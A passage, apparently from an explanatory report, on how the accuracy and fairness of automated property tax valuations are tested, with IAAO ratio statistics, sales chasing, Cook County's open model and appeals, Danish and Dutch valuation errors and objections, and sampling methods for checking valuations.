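The PRD can also miss a real pattern, because one or two very expensive homes can dominate it. In a demonstration with 54 sales in the IAAO's draft, the PRD is 0.993, which looks excellent. But the price-related bias, another statistic, shows that the ratios rise by about 19% each time a home's value doubles, so the expensive homes carry too much of the tax.

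The draft therefore proposes a new main test, the Vertical Equity Indicator. It sorts sales into groups by value and compares the median ratios of the cheapest and most expensive groups. The gap should be no more than 10% of the overall median, after allowing for chance. In the demonstration it is 48.5%. In the five-home town the gap between the top and bottom homes is 40%, though five sales are far too few for a proper test.

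Assessors gave a lot of feedback on the indicator, including on how it estimates each home's value to sort the sales. In July the IAAO board decided to call it the preferred measure but let assessors use the others. That is a sensible compromise for now, but it would let an assessor calculate several measures and publicise only the most favourable.

### Homes that sell and homes that don't

A ratio study's sample is not random, because most homes do not sell in a given year, and owners and buyers decide which ones do.

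Suppose a town has 1,000 new homes, assessed at about 100% of their value, and 9,000 old ones, assessed at about 85%. In one year, 300 homes of each kind sell. The median ratio is about 0.92 for the homes sold, which passes, but about 0.86 for the whole town, which fails. The analyst can fix this by studying new and old homes separately or by giving each group its proper weight.

Cook County's assessor checks whether sold homes differ from the rest by using a regression to try to predict, from a home's characteristics and location, whether it sold in the last two years. If a characteristic predicts selling, the sales over-represent some kinds of home. The test can detect only differences that appear in the records, a weakness the office admits in the notes to its valuation model, *model-res-avm* (2023). The office has no data on fresh paint or new kitchens, so sold homes could be in better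 condition than the rest without the test detecting it.

A stronger test is to pay independent appraisers to value a random sample of all homes, sold and unsold. The IAAO's draft says the appraisers should not see the assessor's values, and the assessor should not learn which homes are in the sample until the roll is final. Otherwise the assessor could correct only those homes' values. Because appraisals are expensive, the draft also accepts values from a second automated model, preferably of a different statistical type. However, two models can make the same errors, and the draft warns that comparing them may show less variation than comparing values with sales.

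### Sales chasing

An assessor can also spoil a ratio study by changing the assessed values of only the homes that have sold. For example, a county might assess every home at 80% of its market value. If 5% of the homes sell during the year and the assessor changes their assessed values to match the prices, a study of those sales gives a median ratio of 1.00 and a COD of zero. The other 95% of homes are still assessed at 80%, so recent buyers pay 25% more tax than neighbours in identical houses.

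Assessors call this sales chasing. It can be a deliberate trick, but it can also happen when an employee sees a new sale price and reasonably thinks the record should reflect it.

The IAAO draft describes several ways to detect it:

- **Compare the changes in value.** If the assessor raised sold homes by 10% and similar unsold homes by 4%, something is probably wrong. The draft treats a gap of more than five points as a likely sign of sales chasing if it is also statistically significant. The analyst must first remove homes that have changed physically, such as those with a new extension.
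- **Compare values per square foot** for sold and unsold homes of the same kind.
- **Split the sales by date.** The analyst runs one study on sales the assessor knew about and another on sales that took place after the values were final. If the first looks much better, only the second counts.
- **Count the ratios close to the centre.** If the best COD anyone could realistically achieve for these homes is 10, about 13% of the ratios should be within two percentage points of the middle. A study with 40% of them there is too good to be true. This test needs more than 30 sales.
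- **Value the unsold homes with an independent model** and see whether the assessor's values for them are at the same level as for the sold ones.

Splitting sales by date and testing values on the later ones is probably the best routine test, since it needs only sale records and the assessor can't adjust a value to match a sale that hasn't happened yet. Montana Department of Revenue's *Measuring the Quality of Reappraisal* (2025) tested the state's new values, which date from 1 January 2024, on sales from the following six months. Colorado's auditors compare sold and unsold homes. In San Matteo Data Analytics' *2025 Property Assessment Study Yuma County* (2025), homes had a median ratio of 1.00, a COD of 13.47 and a PRD of 1.01. The county also passed the sold/unsold check, which makes those three figures more believable.

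A coefficient of dispersion (COD) below 5 should arouse suspicion unless the homes are nearly identical. But a COD of 10 doesn't rule out sales chasing, because an assessor who changes valuations to match sale prices for only half the sold homes will still get an acceptable figure.

Analysts can also make a study's results look better by excluding sales that don't fit. Some sales, such as those between relatives, have to be excluded. But in one of the draft's examples, removing two extreme ratios from a set of 14 cuts the COD from 32.3 to 15.6. The draft therefore calls on assessors to limit and disclose such removals.

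### How Cook County came to publish its model

In 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Cook County assessor had for years overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones. The assessor, Joseph Berrios, and the head of the county board asked a non-profit consulting firm to investigate. The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor's Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018) reports that the overall level of home assessments appeared to meet the county's rule, which sets them at 10% of market value, but their uniformity fell short of the profession's standards.

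Voters replaced Berrios with Fritz Kaegi in 2018. His office dropped the old regressions, which ran separately for each township in closed software, and since 2021 has used a single machine-learning model for the whole county. The model is a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It is trained on about 400,000 sales over nine years and values about 1.1 million homes. In a talk published as Posit's *Open source property assessment* (2023), the office's staff said that anyone can download the code and data and rerun the valuation.

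Publishing the valuation model lets a researcher or a suspicious owner find mistakes that would stay hidden in a vendor's secret model, but it does not supply missing data. The office's staff can't see interiors. Over 98% of the homes have the same recorded condition, so the office leaves condition out of its model.

Missing data of this kind can make assessments regressive even if nobody intends it. Suppose two houses look identical in the records, but one is run-down and sells for $200,000, while the other is well kept and sells for $400,000. The model has to give both the same value, say $300,000. The ratios are then 1.50 and 0.75, and the PRD for the pair is 1.13. Better software won't fix this, because the records don't show how the houses differ. Kaegi's office accepts the point in its *Chicago Reassessment Report 2024* (2025), which names better data on homes as a key to further improvement.

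To test the model, the office holds back the most recent 10% of sales and compares those prices with the predictions of a model that hasn't been trained on them. The office then retrains the model on all the sales before producing the final values. Comparing the final values with the same sales would make the valuations look somewhat better than they are, since the model has now been trained on those prices. The IAAO notes that a model which fits its sales too closely can have the same effect as sales chasing. Using sales from after the valuation date also avoids this problem.

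### What the staff may change

After the model has run, analysts review the values neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Under the office's *Desk Review* policy, they look for values that are far from a recent sale price, have changed a lot since the previous year, or are out of line with similar homes nearby. The policy sets no numerical thresholds, so each analyst decides what counts as unusual.

When a home looks odd, the analyst reads the deed to see whether the sale was genuine, checks the recorded characteristics against aerial and other photographs, and searches old files for typing errors. If the records are wrong, the analyst corrects them and a senior data scientist recalculates the value with the same model. The analyst doesn't choose the new figure. A value can also change if the senior data scientist thinks the software has made an error, or if the assessor or another senior official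 authorises it. Every change needs a comment on file.

The policy separates the person who spots a problem from the person who produces the number, which is a good answer to the worry that people nudge a model's figures in a convenient direction. It is also a partial defence against sales chasing, because an unusual ratio "alone does not justify a change", so an analyst can't simply replace the model's $300,000 with last month's sale price of $340,000.

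Analysts will tend to correct more mistakes in the records of sold homes than of unsold ones, because only sold homes have a ratio of assessed value to sale price that can look odd. If a wrong floor area is equally common in both groups at first, the sold homes end up more accurately valued, and a ratio study then overstates the accuracy of the unsold homes' valuations. The office could measure this by sending analysts a random selection of unsold homes and counting how many records need correcting.

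The review is also quite different from the Dutch system, where a valuer approves each figure. A Cook County analyst who scans a neighbourhood and stops to check six homes has not meaningfully approved the values of the other 400, for which the assessor is responsible.

### Recent results, and what appeals do to them

The newest evidence on Cook County's homes is encouraging but incomplete. The office cites an outside report from September 2025, which found that fairer assessments had saved owners of low- and middle-priced homes $1.9 billion in tax. That suggests assessments have become much less regressive.

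The results for uniformity are weaker. Liu's study put the mean absolute error at 28.0% in Chicago in 2021 and 15.9% in the northern suburbs after the new model arrived. The COD equals the mean absolute percentage error when the median ratio is 1.00. So if the median ratio was close to 1.00 and nobody had removed extreme sales, the COD would have been about 28 in Chicago, nearly twice the usual limit, and just over the limit in the northern suburbs. Chicago is an old city with very mixed housing, and the draft allows a COD of up to 25 in distressed areas, but the city as a whole would have difficulty qualifying as one.

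Owners can appeal the assessor's figures to the Board of Review, a separate elected body whose decisions the assessor must accept. The Cook County Board of Review (2026) reports that it decided appeals on 578,057 parcels for the 2024 tax year, or roughly 30% of the county's parcels. Individual review is therefore common, but owners choose which properties get it.

The 2024 reassessment of Chicago shows how much that can matter:

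| Stage | Homeowners' share of the city's assessed value |
|---|---|
| Before the reassessment | 51% |
| After the assessor's new values | 49% |
| After the Board of Review's decisions | 54% |

The Board cut commercial values by 17% and residential values by 1%. The Cook County Assessor's Office says these cuts shifted five percentage points of the city's property tax burden onto homeowners. The Board replies that it corrects over-assessments using evidence from owners. Each body is defending its own work, but a county study of more than 1,000 commercial sales from 2020 to 2022 gives the assessor some outside support. It found that appeals generally left commercial property under-assessed.

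A ratio study of the assessor's values can therefore have good results even when the values that determine tax bills are unfair. Under the IAAO's draft, a reassessment year should have at least four studies, one each of the old values, the preliminary values, the values in the notices to owners, and the values after the first round of appeals. State agencies that check the county should, where possible, include changes made by local appeal boards. Leaving out the Board's decisions would be odd in Cook County, because they changed homeowners' share more than the reassessment did.

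### What happens when a county fails

A bad statistic doesn't automatically lead to action. The sales are only a sample, so the IAAO draft tells state agencies to work out a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true median for all properties. The agency should act only if the whole interval lies outside the accepted range of 90% to 110%. The draft gives three cases:

| Median ratio in the sample | Confidence interval | Does the state act? |
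|---|---|---|
| 92% | 86% to 101% | No |
| 88% | 81% to 95% | No |
| 84% | 79% to 88% | Yes |

The state bears the burden of proof, which protects a competent assessor from an unlucky sample but also protects a poor assessor with few sales. A rural county whose confidence interval runs from 70% to 95% could fail on its median every year without ever facing an order.

Under the draft, the agency can either lower the confidence level by five points a year, down to 70%, which narrows the interval, or act after the median has failed five years in a row. If the true level were acceptable, a sample median should fall below the range no more than about half the time, so the chance of five such failures in a row is at most one in 32, or 3%. But this calculation assumes a new set of sales each year. Indiana lets counties use up to five years of sales, so five consecutive failures could largely reflect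 the same sales.

Once the evidence is strong enough, the state may start by advising the assessor. It should let the assessor respond or correct the values before it issues an order.

If the assessment level is wrong, the state can order an adjustment, which the IAAO calls direct equalization. For example, if homes have a median ratio of 0.80 and shops 1.00, the state can multiply every home's value by 1.25 so that homeowners as a group pay their proper share.

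Indirect equalization changes how governments share money without changing owners' assessments. If a district's homes are on the roll at $750 million and the ratio study shows they are assessed at 75% of market value, the state treats the district as having $1 billion of property when it distributes school funding. The Idaho State Tax Commission says the results also affect how much tax the Boise School District may levy.

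Neither kind of multiplier would help the five-home town. Its median ratio is already 1.00, and multiplying every value by the same number would leave the PRD at 1.07. The state would have to order a revaluation, in which the assessor values the properties again. Illinois applies a multiplier to Cook County's values and did so throughout the years when cheap homes were overvalued. The change came after newspaper reports and an election.

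An individual owner gets nothing automatically from a failed study. The IAAO says these statistics can't show whether any one assessment is right, and a county with excellent results can still have a few homes assessed at twice their value. But owners can use the results in an appeal. If a home is worth $300,000 and the county assesses homes at 80% of their value on average, its owner can argue for an assessment of $240,000, because one of $300,000, though accurate, would mean paying 25% more tax than is typical for a home of that value.

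## Danish and Dutch tax valuations: what happens when owners dispute a model's figure

Owners' objections can reveal errors in individual valuations that a ratio study misses. Denmark and the Netherlands both use models to value homes for tax and let owners dispute a final valuation. In 2023, though, Denmark published 1.8 million preliminary valuations that owners had no right to appeal.

### The Danish model and the staff behind it

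Denmark suspended its old property valuations in 2013, after the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, criticised them as uneven and imprecise. For years afterwards, homeowners paid tax based on valuations from 2011 or 2012. Rigsrevisionen's *Den offentlige ejendomsvurdering* put property tax revenue at about 38 billion kroner (€5 billion) in 2012.

The valuation agency, Vurderingsstyrelsen, runs the new system and values each home every two years. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Foreløbige ejendomsvurderinger af ejerboliger* (2024), an investigation by the parliamentary ombudsman, reprints the agency's own account of how it works. The model starts from past sales of comparable homes and adjusts for the characteristics of the home in question. It produces two figures, because Denmark taxes both:

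- The property value is the expected price of the house and plot together. Under the 2017 law, a valuation can differ from the sale price by about 20% either way without counting as wrong.
- The land value is what the plot would fetch if it were empty and the buyer could put it to the most profitable use that planning rules allow.

For a final valuation, the software marks homes with missing data, unusual features or doubtful planning records, and staff check them. Staff completed 1,207,000 of these checks for the first 500,000 valuations, or more than two per home, and over half concerned planning data. Early experience suggested that the checks changed the model's result in 25–30% of cases, though often only slightly. The owner sees the data before the agency settles the figure, and can appeal afterwards.

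### 1.8 million valuations without a right of appeal

New tax rules that took effect on 1 January 2024 required values from 2022, but the agency could not finish the final valuations in time. Folketinget, the Danish parliament, therefore let it publish preliminary valuations straight from the model. The agency did not have to hear the owners or give reasons, and it could use register data even if they were obviously wrong. In an answer to Folketinget, a minister explained that a valuation is an administrative decision, which normally requires a hearing and reasons, but that special legislation can set those requirements aside.

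The government had a reasonable case for this. Final valuations would later replace the preliminary ones, and the agency would then recalculate the tax. People who owned their homes before 2024 also got a rebate so that the new rules would not raise their tax, but later buyers did not get one.

The agency published the figures on 12 September 2023. For 68,100 homes, or just under 4%, the land alone was valued at more than the house and land together. That can be correct if a buyer would want to demolish the house, but the agency accepted that for an ordinary home it normally indicates an error. For example, a house with a large garden might be worth 4 million kroner. If the planning register shows room for eight building plots in the garden, when a nature protection line allows only one, the model might value the land at 8 million.

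Within a month, the agency had received 10,315 written enquiries and answered about 15,700 phone calls. An owner could get a preliminary valuation changed only in certain situations, such as a sale, a purchase or a major rebuilding. A buyer or seller also had to show that the price differed from the valuation by more than 20%. The agency changed 1,619 of the first 3,777 valuations that buyers and sellers asked it to reconsider. It also logged 8,301 callers who did not qualify for a change but thought their valuation was far off.

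The agency could revise valuations on its own initiative, and by mid-November it had changed about 95,600, including some for properties that combine a home and a business. Staff corrected 5,000 by hand, and adjustments to the model changed another 55,600. The remaining 35,000 or so carried over corrections from the owners' final 2020 valuations. Adjusting the model also helps owners who never complained.

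For the manual review, the agency looked only at homes whose land value exceeded the property value by at least 3 million kroner, about €400,000. Its rounded figures show the effect:

| Land value above property value by | Homes on 12 September | Homes on 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 million kroner | 62,900 | 58,800 |
| 3–5 million kroner | 3,100 | 700 |
| More than 5 million kroner | 2,200 | 500 |

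The agency had dealt with most of the extreme cases, but nearly 60,000 homes still had a land value higher than their total value. It promised to check them all by hand before sending out final valuations.

### Why a good average did not prevent the errors

After publication, the agency compared its valuations of houses with sale prices per square metre. The national average was about 1% too high, and the averages for individual municipalities were roughly right. The agency saw no sign of systematic overvaluation or undervaluation.

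That is a fair conclusion about the average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The public broadcaster DR compared the preliminary valuations of about 82,000 recently sold properties with their sale prices. The local news outlet Nordsøposten reported that more than one in three valuations were off by over 20%. In the small town of Vrå, the share was 75%. Price changes during the year of sales that DR used, and buyers who paid unusually high or low prices, may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the official expectation that most valuations would fall within 20% of the final figure and the rest would be exceptions.

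A more basic problem is that the agency's comparison covered only property values, and the worst errors were in the land values. A house sells together with its plot, so the land has no separate sale price. In later corrections, the agency changed about 50,600 land values by more than 20%, but only about 1,800 property values by that much.

Before publication, the agency ran statistical tests, looked for outliers and had specialists examine samples, some from types of property that had caused problems before. Its checks of the finished data produced only about nine observations, and it judged the quality sufficient for preliminary taxation.

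The agency could have found all 68,100 homes with a simple check for land values higher than the property value. Its casework system already marked such homes for staff, but the preliminary valuations bypassed that system because they were meant to save staff time. The agency could have run the check anyway and withheld the worst figures, or at least warned the owners.

The weakness in the planning data was not a surprise either. *L 113*, a ministry reply to parliament (Bruus and Wendel, 2023), reproduces a question about a February 2022 meeting where, according to DR, officials discussed 7,400 planning-data errors in the first 50,000 valuations.

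### What the ombudsman and the auditors concluded

The ombudsman accepted that parliament had allowed for some wrong valuations, but found that the agency should have done more to find and prevent the very skewed ones before publication. He found that neither the special law nor the difficulty of a large IT project excused the agency. He also thought that publishing such skewed valuations did not support trust in the tax authorities. The agency agreed that it could have done more. The tax minister, who had described some valuations as "completely on the moon", said people would have had a very different experience if the agency had taken out the 68,000 homes first.

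Denmark's national auditor criticised how the ministry had managed the project, and the minister accepted the criticism (Rigsrevisionen, 2022). The auditor later followed up on the timetable and stated that it was not examining the quality of the valuations already sent out (Rigsrevisionen, 2024). In a further note, it asked what the ministry was doing to ensure the quality of the final valuations, but considered it too early to assess the answer. Complaints and news reports therefore led to an official finding on the skewed figures before any audit did.

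The delays and errors have been expensive, although there is no clear total. The state is repaying 13.5 billion kroner (€1.8 billion) to owners who paid too much tax on the old valuations between 2011 and 2020. That sum does not include the cost of building and running the new system.

### Errors in the final valuations

Unlike the skewed figures of 2023, final valuations go through the full procedure. In September 2026 the tax authorities admitted that a model error had affected about 100,000 final valuations, covering roughly a third of all owner-occupied flats in Denmark. *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert* (Elmelund, 2026) reports that about 20,000 were off by more than 20%, some too high and others too low. The agency's director called the error regrettable but said it caused no great problem for most of the flats.

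Owners can't easily notice this kind of error. If a model overvalues a whole type of flat by 15%, neighbours' valuations agree with one another, and each is still within the 20% margin. Staff who check only marked cases may miss it too. Comparing valuations with sale prices separately for each type of flat is more likely to reveal it.

The agency had found a second error, in the valuations of about 30,000 single-storey shops and offices. According to *Skat retter fejl* (Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen, 2026), the correction raises land values by over 70% for one type of property.

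Thousands of Danish homeowners will probably not get a final 2022 valuation this year either (Ambrosius, 2026, *Ny forsinkelse truer tusindvis af boligejere*). They cannot appeal until they receive it, so they are still waiting more than three years after the preliminary figures came out. Parliament's tax committee had already asked how long the authorities could lawfully postpone appeals (Folketinget, 2024, *SAU Alm.del*). In an October poll, two out of three Danes said they did not trust the valuations (Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen and Fyhn, 2026, *Ny måling*).

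### Dutch municipalities and their supervisor

Dutch municipalities value about 9.5 million properties every year under the WOZ law, for use in local property tax, national taxes and some rent rules. Municipal staff adjust some of the model's results by hand. The whole operation cost €205 million in 2025, or €21.70 per property.

A national supervisor, the Waarderingskamer, has to approve a municipality's values before owners receive them. In the latest round, described in Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), the supervisor selected 80 of the 342 municipalities for closer examination. It analysed complete files of their provisional values and the data behind them, compared the values with those of its own validation model, and then carried out audits. About 15 municipalities had to repeat all or part of the examination because their valuations or property data were not good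 enough. Two could not send out their values until 31 March. For the other municipalities, the supervisor relied on their own quality analyses.

Hooijmans and Lechner (2026), in *Toezichtplan Waarderingskamer 2026*, explain that organisations with poor scores get more attention than those with good scores, and large organisations more than small ones. This is a sensible way to find problems, but because the municipalities are not selected at random, the 15 failures out of 80 are a poor guide to the country as a whole.

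The supervisor uses sampling to check property records. Waarderingskamer's *Onderzoek kwaliteit taxaties wpd 2025* (2025), a presentation for municipalities, suggests using homes with a published asking price as a random sample. Staff compare the details with the municipal records, correct any mistakes, and analyse the result even if nothing needed correcting. If a municipality has done no recent check of its own, the supervisor examines some records itself and investigates further if it finds many oddities. It also looks at how many model values staff have changed by hand.

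Homes for sale are a convenient sample because their advertisements often show the floor plan and the kitchen, but like the sales in a ratio study, they are not a random sample of all homes.

### The Supreme Court judgment of 2018

On 17 August 2018, in a case about a WOZ value set by a municipality (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316), the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on decisions that come wholly or partly from an automated process. If an owner wants to check and contest such a decision, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it open to inspection. The court reasoned that the dispute would otherwise be unfair, because the owner would face a "black box" and only the authority would know what the decision rested on.

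The Supreme Court drew on a 2017 ruling about nitrogen permit software by the Council of State, the highest general administrative court. The Council had required authorities to publish this information on their own initiative. The Supreme Court's wording is narrower, since the duty arises when an owner wants to check the figure.

Suppose a municipality values the 100 m² terraced house at €300,000. To check that, the owner would want to see:

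- the floor area, building year and other recorded characteristics
- the sales that the municipality used, and how it adjusted their prices to the valuation date
- how much of the value it attributes to the land
- any scores it gave the house for quality, upkeep and location

An owner who has a floor plan showing 88 m² needs only the first item to get a correction. Most owners would find this list more useful than the model's code, which Cook County publishes.

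Dutch courts have since had to decide how far the duty extends, for example whether it covers scales of land prices and the scores for quality and upkeep. A municipality that withholds such information does not automatically lose the dispute over the value. It must make a plausible case that the value is not too high, but may be able to do so with other evidence, such as a new comparison with nearby sales. If it succeeds, the €300,000 valuation stands, though the owner may still recover the costs of the case.

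Even when a municipality fully discloses a figure, it may be unable to justify it if nobody knows where the figure came from. An advocate-general at the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office that advises the Supreme Court, discussed the black-box cases in connection with properties valued by their replacement cost. Municipalities value these properties using national guides, which include a residual value for what a building is still worth at the end of its life. The advocate-general suggested investigating whether rules could derive that value from market data in a way that others can verify. If not, the advocate-general added, it might be time to give up and set the value at zero.

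Disclosure rules are becoming more specific. From 2027, the valuation report a homeowner receives must contain certain elements, and many reports sent in 2026 already contained them.

### What an owner can get that a statistic cannot provide

The supervisor approves a municipality's values as a whole, so an owner who thinks €300,000 is too much still needs a municipal official who can look up what the model used, explain it and change the figure. Most Danish owners had no such official in 2023, although the agency had up to 100 people answering the telephone.

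An objection, by contrast, is limited to a single property. An official who corrects one floor area from 100 m² to 88 m² learns little about the other houses on the street, unless the official also checks whether the same builder's plans caused errors there.

In 2014, Slovenia's Constitutional Court stopped the use of mass valuations for tax when it struck down a new property tax. One of its objections was that parliament had left essential valuation rules to government regulations, a problem that statistical accuracy could not have fixed.

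### Who objects

Dutch figures show how much the number of objections depends on things other than the quality of the valuations:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Homes with an objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Of these, filed by no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Share of objections upheld | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | not yet known |

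A no-cure-no-pay firm objects for the owner free of charge and earns its money from the costs the municipality has to pay if the objection succeeds. These payments fell from €41 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025, after the government made the business less profitable. Such firms have a reason to pick cases they can win cheaply, and these may not involve the homes with the largest errors.

The Waarderingskamer presents the fall in objections in 2026 as striking, given how much values rose, and attributes most of it to the firms' withdrawal. But objections that owners filed without a firm rose by nearly 40%, from 132,000 to 184,000. Some of these owners may have used a firm in earlier years, but one would also expect more objections after a steep rise in values.

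The supervisor also notes that objections in 2025 changed the value of fewer than 1% of homes, and takes this as confirmation that the values are stable. That is weak evidence, because nobody objected for about 97% of homes. A municipality with 10,000 homes could badly overvalue 500 of them and undervalue another 500 just as badly. If 330 owners objected and 90 got a reduction, the municipality would change 0.9% of its values, although 10% were badly wrong. Owners of undervalued homes have little reason to object, so objections mostly correct overvaluations.

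People may also file few objections because they do not know how to object or do not expect to win. Motivaction's *Onderzoek vertrouwen in de uitvoering van de Wet WOZ* (2026) surveyed 1,223 people, 870 of them homeowners. According to the Waarderingskamer, trust in the values had risen slightly, but groups of residents still differed in their trust and in their willingness to object. In Denmark, the rules limited who could get a correction in 2023, since people who were buying or selling could get one that other owners could not.

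In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government agreed that a large number of successful objections should prompt an inquiry into a municipality's valuations. A small number is not equally strong evidence that the valuations are accurate. A new duty for municipalities to contact homeowners periodically and verify the recorded characteristics before setting the value is more promising. It can reach owners who would never file an objection, including those whose recorded floor area is too small, though these owners may be slow to reply because a correction could raise their valuation.

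## What a random sample can and cannot establish

Owners' objections reveal only the errors that owners notice and dispute. A random sample does not depend on who complains, because the checker is equally likely to pick any valuation. But the sample covers only a small part of the valuations, and neither the RICS duty to take dip samples nor the American mortgage rule specifies how large it should be.

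### What a clean sample of 100 rules out

Suppose a firm sends out 20,000 figures a month and calls a figure bad if it is more than 20% away from the benchmark value. A surveyor checks 100 figures at random and finds no bad ones. How many of the 20,000 could still be bad?

If 1% of all figures are bad, each draw has a 99% chance of producing a good one. The chance that all 100 are good is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. The same calculation for other shares gives:

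| Share of bad figures | Bad figures in the month | Chance that all 100 draws are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 61% |
| 1% | 200 | 37% |
| 2% | 400 | 13% |
| 3% | 600 | 5% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.6% |

Statisticians conventionally rule out any share of bad figures that would produce a sample this clean no more than 5% of the time. Here that excludes anything above about 3%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 600 figures are bad. This confidence level means that if the share were 3% or more, at most one sample in twenty would be this clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true share is below 3%.

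A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean draws. To rule out a bad share of 1%, the firm therefore needs about 300. The exact number is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 draws

The upper limit on the share of bad figures rises if the surveyor finds some in the sample. If one figure in a sample of 100 is bad, the overall share could be as high as 4.7%, and if two are bad, it could be as high as 6.2%. A firm that finds 12 bad figures in a sample of 200 can put the share between about 3% and 10%, or 600 to 2,000 figures a month.

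The sample size needed depends little on the size of the batch. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a firm must check 296 randomly chosen valuations from a batch of 20,000, or 258 from a batch of 1,000, and find no errors. A rule to check a fixed percentage would therefore work badly. At 1%, a firm with 20,000 valuations would check 200 and learn something useful, but a firm with 1,000 would check ten and learn almost nothing.

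The firm can pool clean results across months. After a year of 100 clean draws a month, it has 1,200, enough to rule out an average bad share of 0.25% or more. But if the vendor has just retrained the model, that average is weak evidence about the current month.

To notice when a model gets worse, the firm needs to decide in advance how many bad figures should trigger an investigation. Suppose it checks 100 figures a month and investigates if it finds four or more bad ones. If 1% of all figures are bad, it will have a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the share jumps to 5%, it has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

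### Reviewers who miss errors

These calculations assume that the surveyor recognises every bad figure. If 1% of figures are bad and the surveyor misses half of them, each draw has only a 0.5% chance of being marked as bad. The chance that a sample of n draws appears clean is then 0.995ⁿ, and the firm needs 598 draws instead of 299.

That works only if reviewers miss problems by chance. Desktop checks cannot find a rotten roof, however many the firm does, so it would have to inspect some of the homes in person. These inspections would also show how often desk reviewers miss other problems, which the firm needs to know before it can interpret any of its samples.

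### Errors that hide in rare groups

Suppose 2% of the homes are flats above shops, and the model gets one in five of them badly wrong. That makes 400 such flats a month and 80 bad valuations, or 0.4% of all valuations. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of the 80 is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%, and in that case the firm would see no sign of the problem.

The sample would normally include only about two flats above shops, so a reviewer who found one of them badly overvalued could not tell whether the error was part of a pattern or due to chance.

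Stratified sampling divides the valuations into groups and draws at random from each, so it takes fewer checks to find errors concentrated in a small group. If one in five valuations of flats above shops is wrong, checking 14 of them is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. A simple random sample of all homes would need 748 homes for the same chance of finding one of these errors.

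A stratified sample over-represents the small groups on purpose, so the firm has to weight the results before it says anything about the whole month. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Figures in the month | Checked | Bad figures found | Estimated bad figures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary houses and flats | 18,000 | 200 | 1 | 90 |
| New-build flats | 1,600 | 50 | 5 | 160 |
| Flats above shops | 400 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
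| Total | 20,000 | 300 | 16 | 330 |

The reviewers found 16 bad figures in 300, or 5.3%, but the estimate for the month is 330 in 20,000, or 1.65%. The estimate of 90 bad figures among ordinary homes is the least certain part, because it is based on only one bad figure. The true number in that group could be from two or three to about 500.

The European AVM Alliance asks vendors to break down their test results by relevant categories, such as property type, area and price range, and to show for each the number of cases and the share of estimates within 10%, 15% and 20% of the benchmark. The number of cases matters because a vendor that tested only six flats above shops can easily have an excellent score for them.

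When stratifying a sample, the firm can group homes only by characteristics in its records, so it can't create a group for homes with unrecorded damp. The number of reviews it can carry out also limits the number of groups. Fourteen draws from each of 200 postcode districts would take 2,800 reviews.

### Targeted checks and the random part they need

Many firms would rather check the figures that look suspicious, such as those far above the last sale price. If these warning signs predict errors well, this finds more errors per hour than random checking. A computer can apply some of these tests to every figure with almost no extra work. One such test would catch the Danish land values that exceeded the value of the whole property.

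Targeted checks can't show how many errors remain elsewhere. If the software flags 1,000 of the 20,000 figures, and reviewers check 150 of those and find 45 errors, that suggests about 30% of the flagged figures are wrong. It gives no information about the other 19,000. The flags may also reflect last year's problems. A rule written after a run of errors in new-build flats won't find a new fault in the valuation of bungalows.

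The firm therefore needs to check some unflagged figures at random as well, but it would learn little from a very small sample. If it checks 50 and they are all good, as many as 5.8% of the unflagged figures, or 1,100, could still be bad. If it checks 300 and they are all good, it could rule out a bad share above 1%, or 190 figures.

The random part of the sample also tests the flags. If reviewers find bad valuations about as often among unflagged homes as among flagged ones, the flags are useless and the firm should replace them.

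### Sending the least certain figures to a valuer

A confidence score is a natural way to choose which figures a valuer should see. The European AVM Alliance calls the user's conditions for accepting a figure "output rules" and the share of valuations that meet them the "pass rate". A stricter rule lowers the pass rate and sends more homes to valuers.

This makes sense only if the low-scoring figures really are less accurate. A simple test, called selective regression in computer science, is to remove the least certain predictions and see whether the average error of the rest falls. *UQGNN* (2025) applied it to a model that makes forecasts across places and times, not to house prices. Removing the most uncertain predictions first lowered the average error, while removing predictions without regard to uncertainty left it almost unchanged.

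A lender could do the same with a file of past estimates and later sale prices. The results for a useful and a useless score might look like this:

| Share of estimates kept | Mean absolute error, useful score | Mean absolute error, useless score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 80% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

With the useful score, the first tenth of the estimates sent to a valuer had an average error of 22.5%, so they are worth the valuer's time. The next tenth averaged about 13%, and the one after that under 10%. The lender could reasonably stop after the first or second tenth.

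The lender still needs a random sample of the figures that passed, because those figures will include the errors the score can't detect.

### Testing the model's range

Some models give a range instead of a confidence score, for example 252,000 to 348,000 with a 90% chance of containing the sale price. Statisticians call this range a prediction interval. Testers check these intervals against later sales, as they do confidence scores, and call the share of sale prices that fall inside their intervals the coverage.

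Predicted ranges are often too narrow. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026) trained one model to predict the rent that only 10% of similar listings would fall below, and another to predict the rent that only 10% would exceed. The range between the two should have contained 80% of rents but contained only 64.2%.

A method called conformal prediction corrects this by using the model's past errors to set the width. It works with any kind of model:

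1. The tester sets aside some recent sales, say 1,000, that the model has not seen in training.
2. The model estimates each price, and the tester records the size of each error as a percentage of the estimate.
3. The tester finds the error that 90% of the estimates do not exceed. Suppose it is 16%.
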